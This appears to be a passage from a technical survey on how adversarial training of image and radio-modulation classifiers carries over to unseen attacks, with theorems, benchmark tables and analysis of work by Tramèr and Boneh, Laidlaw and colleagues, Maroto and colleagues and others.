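Lowering the error against one attacker therefore raises it by the same amount against the other. Stronger perturbations from the same sets can only increase the error, and an attacker who can pick the more damaging of the two attacks for each input causes at least as much error as their average.

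Either attack alone is easy to resist when $d=256$, $\alpha=2$ and $p_0=0.95$, with perturbation limits of 0.25 for the $\ell_\infty$ attacker and 2 for the $\ell_1$ attacker.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.25 | $\ell_1$ limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.0% |

The theorem pairs $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$, whereas radio experiments more often pair $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_2$. Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other dual norms, meaning pairs whose exponents have reciprocals that sum to 1, but the extension excludes $\ell_2$, which is dual to itself. The inequality still holds for an $\ell_2$ limit of 2, because reversing $x_0$ takes a change of size 2 in that norm as well. It is less informative there, because the $\ell_2$ attacker can also shift the sum of the weak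 features by $2\sqrt d$. At $\alpha=2$ this shift reduces the second classifier to guessing, so the $\ell_2$ attack would be hard to resist whether or not the training also covered $\ell_\infty$. At $\alpha=4$ the second classifier keeps 97.7% accuracy under the same shift, so there is a real conflict between resisting $\ell_2$ and resisting $\ell_\infty$.

A second theorem replaces the $\ell_1$ attacker with one who slightly rotates or shifts an image, modelled as moving the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. With 49 positions, $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but the error of any single classifier averages about 42.5% or more. An unknown delay is the closest equivalent of a shift in a received signal, so the result could matter for attackers who cannot synchronise with the transmitter.

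Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and need not show that the conflict is inevitable in practice. They hypothesise that networks rely on superficial regularities that share some of the distribution's properties. To support this explanation for modulation classification, one would have to find such features, for example a strong one in a few samples and a weak one spread over all of them, and show that a different attack defeats each. Poor results after training on several attacks would fit this explanation, but a network that is too small or trained too little would also produce them.

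### A bound for larger threat sets

The two-feature theorem gives a case in which robustness cannot carry over. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) look for conditions that guarantee it does. They call an attack unforeseen if its threat set $T$ strictly contains the threat set $S$ used in training. A stronger attack in the same norm fits this definition directly. For an attack in a different norm, they take $T$ to be the union of $S$ and the new attack's threat set.

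They split the network into two parts, $f=g\circ h$. The feature extractor $h$ turns the input into a list of numbers, and the top classifier $g$ turns that list into scores. Write $N(x)$ for the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from $x$. The variation of $h$ is the largest distance between the features of any two such inputs, averaged over the data:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{u,\,u'\in N(x)}\big\|h(u)-h(u')\big\|_2\Big].$$

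Let $R_N(f)$ be the average worst-case loss over $N$. Under two assumptions about smoothness,

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The Lipschitz constants $\sigma$ and $\rho$ limit, respectively, how fast the scores can change as the features change and how fast the loss can change as the scores change. Let $x_T$ be the worst input in $T(x)$. The clean signal $x$ belongs to $S(x)$, so the worst loss in $S(x)$ is at least the loss at $x$. The extra loss is therefore at most the loss at $x_T$ minus the loss at $x$. That difference is at most $\rho\sigma\|h(x_T)-h(x)\|_2$, and the distance between those two feature lists is at most the maximum in the definition of $V$. Averaging over the data gives the bound.

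So a network whose features hardly move under the new attack loses little. The trainer does not know $T$ and cannot measure $V(h,T)$, so Dai and colleagues assume that there is an expansion function, meaning an increasing function $s$, continuous at 0 with $s(0)=0$, such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor that the training could produce. If such a function exists, reducing the variation under the known attack also limits it under the unknown one. They therefore add a penalty on $V(h,S)$ to adversarial training.

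Whether an expansion function exists depends on the threat sets and the kind of network. In ordinary training, $S(x)$ contains only $x$, so the variation over $S$ is zero for every network and gives no information about the variation over $T$. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear feature extractors and $\ell_p$ threat sets if the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the weight matrix is bounded.

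The 256-input classifier shows how loose such a guarantee can be. With the single feature $h(x)=w^{\top}x$, the variation is $2e\|w\|_1$ under the $\ell_\infty$ limit $e$ and $32e\|w\|_2$ under the $\ell_2$ limit $16e$. Since $\|w\|_2\le\|w\|_1$, the $\ell_2$ variation is at most 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ variation, so we can use $s(v)=16v$. This bound is tight for the classifier with all its weight on one input, but 16 times too large for the one with its weight spread evenly. A trainer who measures only the $\ell_\infty$ variation gets the same guarantee for both.

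The bound also limits only the *increase* in loss. A classifier that gives every signal the same scores has zero variation, so its loss does not increase under any attack, but it cannot tell signals apart. Consistent with this, the penalty in Dai and colleagues' experiments usually improved accuracy under wider threat sets but reduced clean accuracy. The bound applies to a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and not to accuracy. Accuracy can drop sharply when many signals lie just on the right side of a boundary, even if the loss rises only a little.

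No one has proved that an expansion function exists for deep networks. Dai and colleagues looked for one empirically. They measured both variations on 315 saved versions of an image network for each training norm, and drew the lowest straight line through the origin that stayed above the points. The line was fitted only to those networks, so points from another architecture or another kind of data could lie above it.

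The bound also assumes that $R_S$ is the true worst-case loss over the training threat set, but training only measures the loss that PGD or FGSM finds. After catastrophic overfitting, the FGSM estimate of $R_S$ is close to zero, but the true value is high. The bound still limits how much the worst-case loss can rise from $S$ to $T$, but the network already fails on attacks within $S$.

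## Image experiments that train on one attack and test on another

The most complete measurements of how robustness carries over from one attack to another come from image classifiers. Experimenters train one network per attack, keep the architecture and data the same, and test every network against every attack. The results form a table with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. Such tables are rare for radio classifiers.

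Accuracy can fall along a row because the training did not cover the new attack or because the new attack is harder for any network to resist. Comparing the networks within a column separates these two causes. Each column includes a network trained on that column's attack, and its accuracy is a realistic target for the others. The gap between their accuracy and that target measures their failure to generalise.

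### Four attacks on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested each copy with AutoAttack under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 of the pixel range and under an $\ell_2$ limit of 1. They also used StAdv, which bends the image by moving pixels small distances, and ReColorAdv, which changes its colours. No norm describes these two attacks well. The last column of the table counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

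| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 4.6 |
| $\ell_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
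| All, one at random | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 |
| All, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
| All, maximum loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 21.2 |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

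TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness. Manifold regularisation uses no adversarial examples.

Robustness to one attack transfers only partly to others, and unevenly. The $\ell_2$-trained network reaches 39.5% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, about four fifths of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's 49.0%. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network reaches only 19.2% under the $\ell_2$ attack, two fifths of the $\ell_2$-trained network's 47.8%. Both do nearly as well against recolouring as the network trained on it, but very badly against spatial distortion. Training on spatial distortion gives almost no protection against the other attacks.

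The difference in shape between the two threat sets is a likelier reason for the lopsidedness than perturbation energy, which does not fit the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation that moves each of them by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$. An $\ell_2$ perturbation at the limit of 1 has a third of the energy. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network therefore fails against perturbations with less energy than those it trained on, while the $\ell_2$-trained network withstands many with more.

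The three rows for training on all attacks differ only in how they combine the four. Choosing one attack at random for each training step works worst. Averaging the four losses keeps about 40% accuracy under both norms but only 20.3% under spatial distortion, while training on the largest loss gives nearly the reverse pattern, with higher accuracy under spatial distortion and lower accuracy under the norms. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, reprint only the maximum-loss version, which makes training on all attacks appear to reduce $\ell_\infty$ accuracy more than it has to. They compare it with their own defence, which cleans the image with a generative network before classification and scores 71.2%, 73.4% and 56.4% under the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and spatial attacks. Those figures warrant more caution than the others, because the cleaning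 step is partly random and makes it harder for an attacker to obtain useful gradients.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual training, which replaces the norm with a distance between the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. That network is either the one being trained or AlexNet, an older image classifier. The method uses none of the four test attacks, yet it does at least as well on all four together as training on them. Laidlaw and colleagues report that it nearly doubles mean accuracy against unseen attacks, from 26% to 49%, but their averages for networks trained on a single attack match the sum of three unseen accuracies divided by four. Dividing by three raises the best of these averages, for $\ell_2$ training, from 25% to 34%, so the relative improvement is closer to 50% than to 100%. An attack built on the perceptual distance itself cut the accuracy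 of the two perceptually trained networks to 2.1% and 9.8%.

Transfer was also lopsided on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, with different perturbation limits. The $\ell_2$-trained network had 46.1% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with 55.7% for the network trained on that attack. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network had 3.7% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 41.0% for the $\ell_2$-trained network.

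### Eight attacks at many strengths

Testing each attack at only one strength can be misleading. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give an example in which an $\ell_2$-trained network seems to resist slight elastic warping of the image but fails when the warping is larger. They therefore tested each network at six strengths per attack.

They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, using eight attacks at various strengths. Besides $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations and elastic warping, the attacks included changes to the coefficients of a JPEG-compressed image, and simulated fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise whose details an optimiser adjusts to mislead the network. To compare attacks of unequal difficulty, they divided a network's summed accuracy by that of the specialists:

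$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the network under } A \text{ at strength } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on } A\text{, at } \varepsilon_k}.$$

A score of 100 means the network matches the best specialists. The last column below averages the scores for the six attacks other than $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. Training limits are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

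| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, $\ell_\infty$ | Score, $\ell_2$ | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, limit 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
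| $\ell_2$, limit 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_2$, limit 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Raising the $\ell_\infty$ training limit to about 4 improved robustness to every attack tested. Raising it from 8 to 16 still improved the $\ell_\infty$ score but lowered the other two, a decline that testing only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have missed. This reversal hardly occurred with $\ell_2$ training.

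An $\ell_2$ limit of 2400 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 allow perturbations of similar energy. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in each image, the $\ell_2$ limit is a change of 6.2 pixel levels. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training at these limits, $\ell_2$ training scored 3 points lower on the $\ell_\infty$ attack, more than 16 higher on the $\ell_2$ attack and 8 higher on the six other attacks. Training on both norms together raised the mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Some combinations lowered scores. A network trained only on elastic warping scored 91 on that attack, but one trained on the same warping together with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations scored 43.

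### A new algorithm under the same limit

Robustness carries over much better when only the attack algorithm changes. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) trained a network with PGD on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03. They ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. Some maximised a different objective, and some used no gradients. The most damaging single run produced an error rate of 52.1%. Counting an image as an error if any run succeeded raised the rate only to 56.0%.

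A far larger comparison in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. It covered 30 robust image networks and a pool of attacks that each look for the smallest successful perturbation. Taking the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image gives the lowest known curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Under $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack alone achieved between 98.3% and 99.9% of the pool's total reduction in accuracy, summed over all perturbation sizes, for every network. Attacks with quite different search methods thus give very similar estimates of how robust these networks are, so a network that resists one strong attack is unlikely to fall to another under the same limit.

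FGSM and PGD give similar accuracy only within the training limit. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at several limits and tested them with both FGSM and 20-step PGD. The network trained at 1/255 was 87.1% accurate under FGSM and 86.8% under PGD at that limit, but at 8/255 its accuracy was 45.3% under FGSM and 20.5% under PGD. Testing it at 8/255 with FGSM alone would therefore make it look more than twice as robust as it is under PGD.

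After catastrophic overfitting, the agreement breaks down even inside the training limit.

### The same attack at greater strength

Hou and Liu also give a complete table of training strength against test strength. The figures below are the accuracies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Doubling the perturbation limit raises the maximum perturbation power by 6 dB.

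| Training limit | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

When the attack strength doubles from 4/255 to 8/255, the accuracy of the network trained at 4/255 drops from 65.5% to 36.6%. But even a network trained at 8/255 reaches only 43.1% against the stronger attack. So 22.4 points of the 28.9-point drop reflect a harder attack, and the other 6.5 reflect the failure to generalise. The network trained at 1/255 and tested at 8/255, which is 18 dB stronger, falls 22.6 points short of the one trained at 8/255. Reporting only the drop in accuracy, without this comparison, would exaggerate the failure to generalise in both cases, and by far more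 in the first.

Training at the highest expected strength is a reasonable precaution, but it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points here. Hou and Liu reduce this loss with a network that takes the perturbation limit as an extra input and trains across the whole range. If the user sets this input to the true strength of the attack, the network reaches 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. In practice the user seldom knows the strength. With the input fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.4%, still three points better than the ordinary specialist. Hou and Liu also tested limits of 5/255 to 7/255, which were not used in training, and the network again did better than the specialist. Those limits all lie between strengths used in training, so the result does not show how the network handles stronger attacks.

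### Rejecting uncertain inputs

Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give confident, correct answers everywhere within the perturbation limit, but not beyond it. Stutz and colleagues suspected that these confident answers fail to extrapolate. Their confidence-calibrated training teaches the network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, in the hope that its confidence will stay low beyond the limit. The user then discards any input on which the network is not confident enough.

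During training, an attack looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The network's target for the resulting input is a mixture of the correct label, with weight $\lambda$, and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,y+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\tfrac1K,\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}.$$

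The weight falls steeply, to $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ at a tenth of the limit and below 0.001 at half the limit. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels, which trains the network to stay confident on clean images. Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass.

They trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.03 and tested with attacks designed to cause confident mistakes. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The ordinary adversarially trained network was also allowed to reject inputs, using the same rule. An $\ell_0$ limit restricts how many values in an input can change, but not how much each can change.

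| Test perturbation | SVHN, ordinary adversarial | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 (as in training) | 48.3 | 39.1 | 59.9 | 68.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 87.1 | 53.1 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| $\ell_2$, 2 | 99.5 | 29.0 | 98.3 | 52.2 |
| $\ell_1$, 24 | 99.8 | 31.7 | 98.0 | 58.8 |
| $\ell_0$, 10 | 89.4 | 3.5 | 72.3 | 23.0 |

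The calibrated network made large gains under other norms on both datasets, and its clean error fell too. On CIFAR-10, however, it did worse than ordinary adversarial training on the attack used in training, and doubling the $\ell_\infty$ limit defeated both networks. Extrapolating uncertainty to larger perturbations therefore failed on CIFAR-10, although it worked on the house-number dataset.

Calibrated networks are also harder to test. On SVHN, the best single attack caused 23.6% error on the calibrated network, while all the attacks together caused 39.1%. For the network with ordinary adversarial training, the gap was only four percentage points. Testing with one attack would therefore have understated the error most for the calibrated network.

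Rejection also changes what counts as a successful defence, because the error rate leaves out images for which every allowed perturbation leads to a rejection. A rejection may be enough for someone who wants to hide a transmitter's modulation, although the operator then knows that something is wrong. Because of noise, a classifier often has low confidence even when it identifies a weak signal correctly. A threshold that accepts 99% of these correctly identified signals would have to be low, so it would also accept more adversarial examples.

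### Benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

The 2019 and 2020 experiments used networks that are now old. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2019 benchmark with eighteen new attacks in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, and tested modern networks as well. Their main measure is the mean accuracy on ImageNet photographs under eight attacks. These include the earlier JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor attacks and newer ones that pixelate the image or overlay wood grain or coloured polygons.

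An ordinary ResNet-50 averages 1.6%. Training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 raises this to 10.0%, and training under an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 raises it to 13.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline for this reason, but nearly all of its lead comes from the JPEG attack. The $\ell_2$-trained network scores 39.7% on that attack, and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network scores 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the $\ell_2$-trained network averages 10.2% and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network 10.4%. Training under $\ell_2$ transfers better to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and JPEG changes, but on this benchmark it has no general advantage against unfamiliar distortions.

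Larger networks with better pretraining perform much better, with or without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, averages 19.2%, even though an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 4/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. A vision transformer with $\ell_\infty$ training averages 25.8% and keeps 57.1% under that $\ell_\infty$ attack. DINOv2, a large network that learnt its features from unlabelled images, has the highest average, 27.7%. It classifies 86.1% of clean images correctly, so even the best network in this comparison loses about two thirds of its accuracy to attacks it has not seen.

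Research still concentrates on the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Of the 30 robust networks that Scionis and colleagues collected in 2026, 22 were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and one on several norms together. The networks' rankings also depend on the strength of the test. When Scionis and colleagues moved the $\ell_2$ limit away from its usual value, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by five places or more. Hou and Liu's table from the same year shows that the dependence on training strength also persists.

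### Differences between images and radio signals

These experiments show that training on one attack can fail to protect a classifier against another, and that the extent of the failure varies greatly between pairs of attacks. The percentages do not carry over to modulation classification.

CIFAR-10 photographs contain little noise, unlike many of the signals in RML2016.10a. At an SNR of −10 dB, a perturbation at 20 dB SPR is 30 dB weaker than the noise, and most errors may be unrelated to the attack. An average over all SNRs would then hide a failure to generalise that is clear on the stronger signals.

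In all the image experiments above, the perturbation reached the network exactly as the attacker had computed it. A radio channel delays, rotates and fades a transmitted perturbation in ways the attacker can only partly predict. Spatial distortion of an image is at best a loose parallel to a small timing error, since both move content instead of adding to it. Norm-trained networks failed almost completely against spatial distortion, which is a reason to test timing errors separately.

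Pixel values have a fixed range, so a limit of 8/255 means much the same for every photograph. The power of a received signal depends on distance and on the receiver's gain, so a fixed $\varepsilon$ would be a strong attack on one signal and a negligible one on another. Converting the image limit to an SPR is also awkward, because much of an image's "power" is plain brightness, which carries little information about what the image contains. For a typical pixel value of 0.5, a change of 8/255 corresponds to an SPR of about 24 dB.

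Images have more inputs than radio signals, which widens the gap between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits of equal energy. The $\ell_2$ limit lets a single input change 16 times as much as the $\ell_\infty$ limit does in an RML2016.10a signal, 55 times as much in a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times as much in an ImageNet-100 image. If this gap causes the failure to generalise, $\ell_\infty$ training should transfer to $\ell_2$ attacks better on the short radio signals than on photographs.

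## Radio simulations that train on one attack and test on others

Radio researchers have published only partial versions of the tables that exist for images, which show how networks trained on different attacks perform against a range of test attacks. In the most complete one, Maroto and colleagues vary the attack's strength in both training and testing but use a single attack algorithm. Experimenters who do change the algorithm usually train one network per defence and test it on several attacks. They rarely train a network on each test attack for comparison, so when a defence fails, it is hard to tell whether it failed to generalise or the attack would defeat any network.

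### Gains against the training attack

For *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues trained a variant of the small VT-CNN2 and a more accurate ResNet on RML2018.01a. They used PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit set relative to each signal's power, with seven steps in training and twenty smaller ones in testing. They recomputed the perturbations throughout training, so outdated examples cannot explain the results. Their standard attack has an SPR of 20 dB. They explain in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) that an attack of this strength lowers accuracy considerably but is weak enough to be hard to detect.

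The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Training | No attack | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 45.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Small | PGD, 20 dB | 37.2 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| Small | PGD, 15 dB | 32.4 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| ResNet | PGD, 20 dB | 36.1 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| ResNet | PGD, 15 dB | 31.2 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 28.1 |

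All the figures are low partly because they average over every SNR in the dataset, and ten of the 26 levels are below 0 dB. Random guessing among the 24 modulations would give 4.2% accuracy.

Adversarial training works against the attack used in training. Under a 20 dB attack, the small network's accuracy rises from 5.1% to 25.1%, but its accuracy on clean signals falls by 8 points. The ResNet gains only 14.8 points under attack and loses 24.7 on clean signals. If a fraction $p$ of all signals carry a 20 dB attack, training the ResNet this way raises its overall accuracy only when $14.8p > 24.7(1-p)$, which means $p$ above about 63%. For the small network, the threshold is 29%.

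Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy on another dataset. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, trained a ResNet on their own simulated signals, with Gaussian noise and SNRs from −6 to 18 dB. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a 20 dB attack from 19.5% to 54.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 57.4%. The test attack was the same seven-step PGD used in training, so the experiment measures the gain only against a seen attack.

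In *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues also ran the test with Gaussian noise, 20 dB weaker than the signal, added to the perturbed signal at the receiver. This imitates an attacker who has no direct access to the classifier's input. The noise makes some of the perturbations aimed at the ordinary ResNet ineffective, and the network's accuracy under a 20 dB attack rises from 17.7% to 25.1%. The accuracy of the ResNet trained at 20 dB barely changes, from 32.5% to 32.8%. The benefit of adversarial training therefore falls by about half for the ResNet, to 7.7 points, but stays at about 20 points for the small network.

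### A stronger attack than in training

The only unseen attacks in the *SafeAMC* table are stronger versions of the training attack, and they affect the two networks differently. The small network trained at 20 dB has 25.1% accuracy against 20 dB attacks and 13.7% against the stronger 15 dB attacks. The same network trained at 15 dB reaches 21.4% against 15 dB attacks. So 3.7 points of the 11.4-point drop are due to the harder attack, and the other 7.7 are due to a failure to generalise. On CIFAR-10, when the perturbation limit doubled from 4/255 to 8/255, the failure to generalise accounted for less than a quarter of the drop.

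Training at 15 dB also makes the small network more accurate against the two weaker attacks than training at 20 dB does. A defender using this network would do better to train against the stronger attack if they can accept losing a further 4.8 points of accuracy on clean signals.

The ResNet, by contrast, does better when trained at 20 dB than at 15 dB. Its accuracy is higher in every column, even against the 15 dB attack (28.6% against 28.1%). That last difference is too small to interpret, because the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet had a reported spread of ±2.7 points in the 2022 experiments. It is unclear why much stronger training brought no benefit at 15 dB and lowered accuracy on clean signals by 4.9 points.

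In the 2021 preprint, Maroto and colleagues blame overfitting, which they think more complex networks are especially prone to. Their 2022 conference version drops this explanation and only advises engineers to tune the training strength as they would any other setting. Overfitting would make robust accuracy much higher on the training signals than on the test signals, but neither version reports it for the training signals.

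The table suggests underfitting instead. The ResNet trained at 15 dB loses only 3.1 points between no attack and a 15 dB attack, so it makes nearly all of its errors on clean signals too. It may have stopped using distinctions that the training attack could erase. If the attack really did erase them, a larger network or longer training would not help.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

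Some perturbations probably do erase the distinction between modulations. Maroto and colleagues adversarially trained the small network on RML2016.10a with 20 dB perturbations and checked which modulations it confused on signals with an SNR of at least 0 dB. Attacks made the ordinarily trained version mistake signals for modulations with similar constellations, such as BPSK for PAM4, which has four points in a line, and 16QAM for 64QAM. Adversarial training made most of these confusions much rarer, but the network could no longer separate 16QAM from 64QAM and behaved like a constant classifier on the pair. Maroto and colleagues believe that a 20 dB perturbation is strong enough to change the true modulation here, in which case no defence can do better than guess between the two.

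A short calculation makes this plausible. Scale both constellations to an average power of 1. The I and Q values of 16QAM are then ±0.316 and ±0.949, and those of 64QAM are ±0.154, ±0.463, ±0.772 and ±1.080. To put every 16QAM point exactly on a 64QAM point, an attacker has to move ±0.316 to ±0.463 and ±0.949 to ±1.080. With all points equally common, the perturbation has an average power of

$$2\times\tfrac12\left(0.147^2+0.131^2\right)\approx0.039,$$

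which is an SPR of 14.1 dB. At 20 dB the attacker can cover half of the distance, and this leaves each symbol about midway between the two constellations. A likelihood test might still favour the right one over a long signal. The label is doubtful at 20 dB, though, and close to worthless at 14 dB.

Adversarial training makes the network learn these doubtful labels as if they were certain, and the 2022 experiments show that this lowers accuracy. Maroto and colleagues knew the exact channel, so they could compute the most probable modulation of each perturbed training signal and discard the signals for which it differed from the label. On the Gaussian channel, this raised the adversarially trained ResNet's clean accuracy from 57.4% to 64.5% and its robust accuracy from 54.7% to 58.4%. Replacing the labels with the computed probabilities gave higher accuracy than discarding signals, at 67.0%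 clean and 59.4% robust. In ordinary training, the same kind of filter raised clean accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The filter did not help on fading channels, where clean accuracy fell from 50.7% to 48.5%. Maroto and colleagues say their probabilities, which assume a purely Gaussian channel, identify wrong labels poorly there.

RML2018.01a, with its dense constellations, has many more pairs of this kind than RML2016.10a. The best accuracy any classifier could reach on it under a 20 dB attack is unknown, and may not be far above the figures in the *SafeAMC* table. Maroto and colleagues suggest setting a separate SPR for each modulation, depending on which other modulations the classifier has to distinguish it from, but none of the experiments below does this.

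### What the trained network responds to

Maroto and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training makes a network use better features. If the only disturbance is Gaussian noise, the maximum-likelihood test compares each received symbol with the constellation points of every candidate modulation. To get a BPSK result from that test, an attacker should therefore move each symbol towards the nearer of the two BPSK points. If a network relies on similar evidence, the perturbation that raises its BPSK score should move the symbols the same way.

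Maroto and colleagues simulated 10,000 signals in each of 16 digital modulations, at an SNR of 20 dB, and trained the small network with and without adversarial training. They computed FGSM perturbations at 20 dB SPR to push each network towards the BPSK label. With the ordinary network, the symbols of a BPSK signal moved in seemingly random directions, although the network's confidence in BPSK rose. With the adversarially trained network, the Q values moved closer to zero, where both BPSK points lie, but the I values did not tighten in the same way. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to the choice of classes, because only BPSK and PAM4 have almost no Q component, so Q is more useful than I for recognising BPSK. On a QPSK signal, the perturbation moved the symbols further towards BPSK with the adversarially trained network than with the ordinary one, yet only the ordinary network misclassified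 it.

If this result holds generally, it is a reason to expect some robustness to unseen attacks, because any attack would have to move the symbols a long way to fool a network that classifies signals by symbol position. Maroto and colleagues also expect such features to transfer better to new channels, but they do not test this. They show only two signals and one target modulation, and they judge the movement by eye.

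### One trained network against seven attacks

*SafeAMC* does not test whether robustness to one attack algorithm extends to another, although later work cites it as evidence that adversarial training fails to generalise across attacks. Both the 2021 preprint and the 2022 conference version measure accuracy only under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, and FGSM appears only in the constellation plots. Maroto and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a companion paper, but on a network without adversarial training, where FGSM did slightly less damage than PGD.

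A direct test came later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, took the RML2018.01a signals with an SNR of 10 dB and fine-tuned a ResNet on ten-step PGD examples with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.16. They tested it on PGD and six other attacks:

- the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD that usually starts from the clean signal;
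- the momentum iterative method (MIM);
- AutoAttack;
- DeepFool, stopped after one to five steps;
- Carlini-Wagner, stopped after one to nine iterations;
- NES, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's answers to many slightly altered inputs.

At the strongest settings, accuracy fell to 30.16% under DeepFool and 32.12% under Carlini-Wagner. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network is much less robust to DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NES because training covered only a predefined set of threats.

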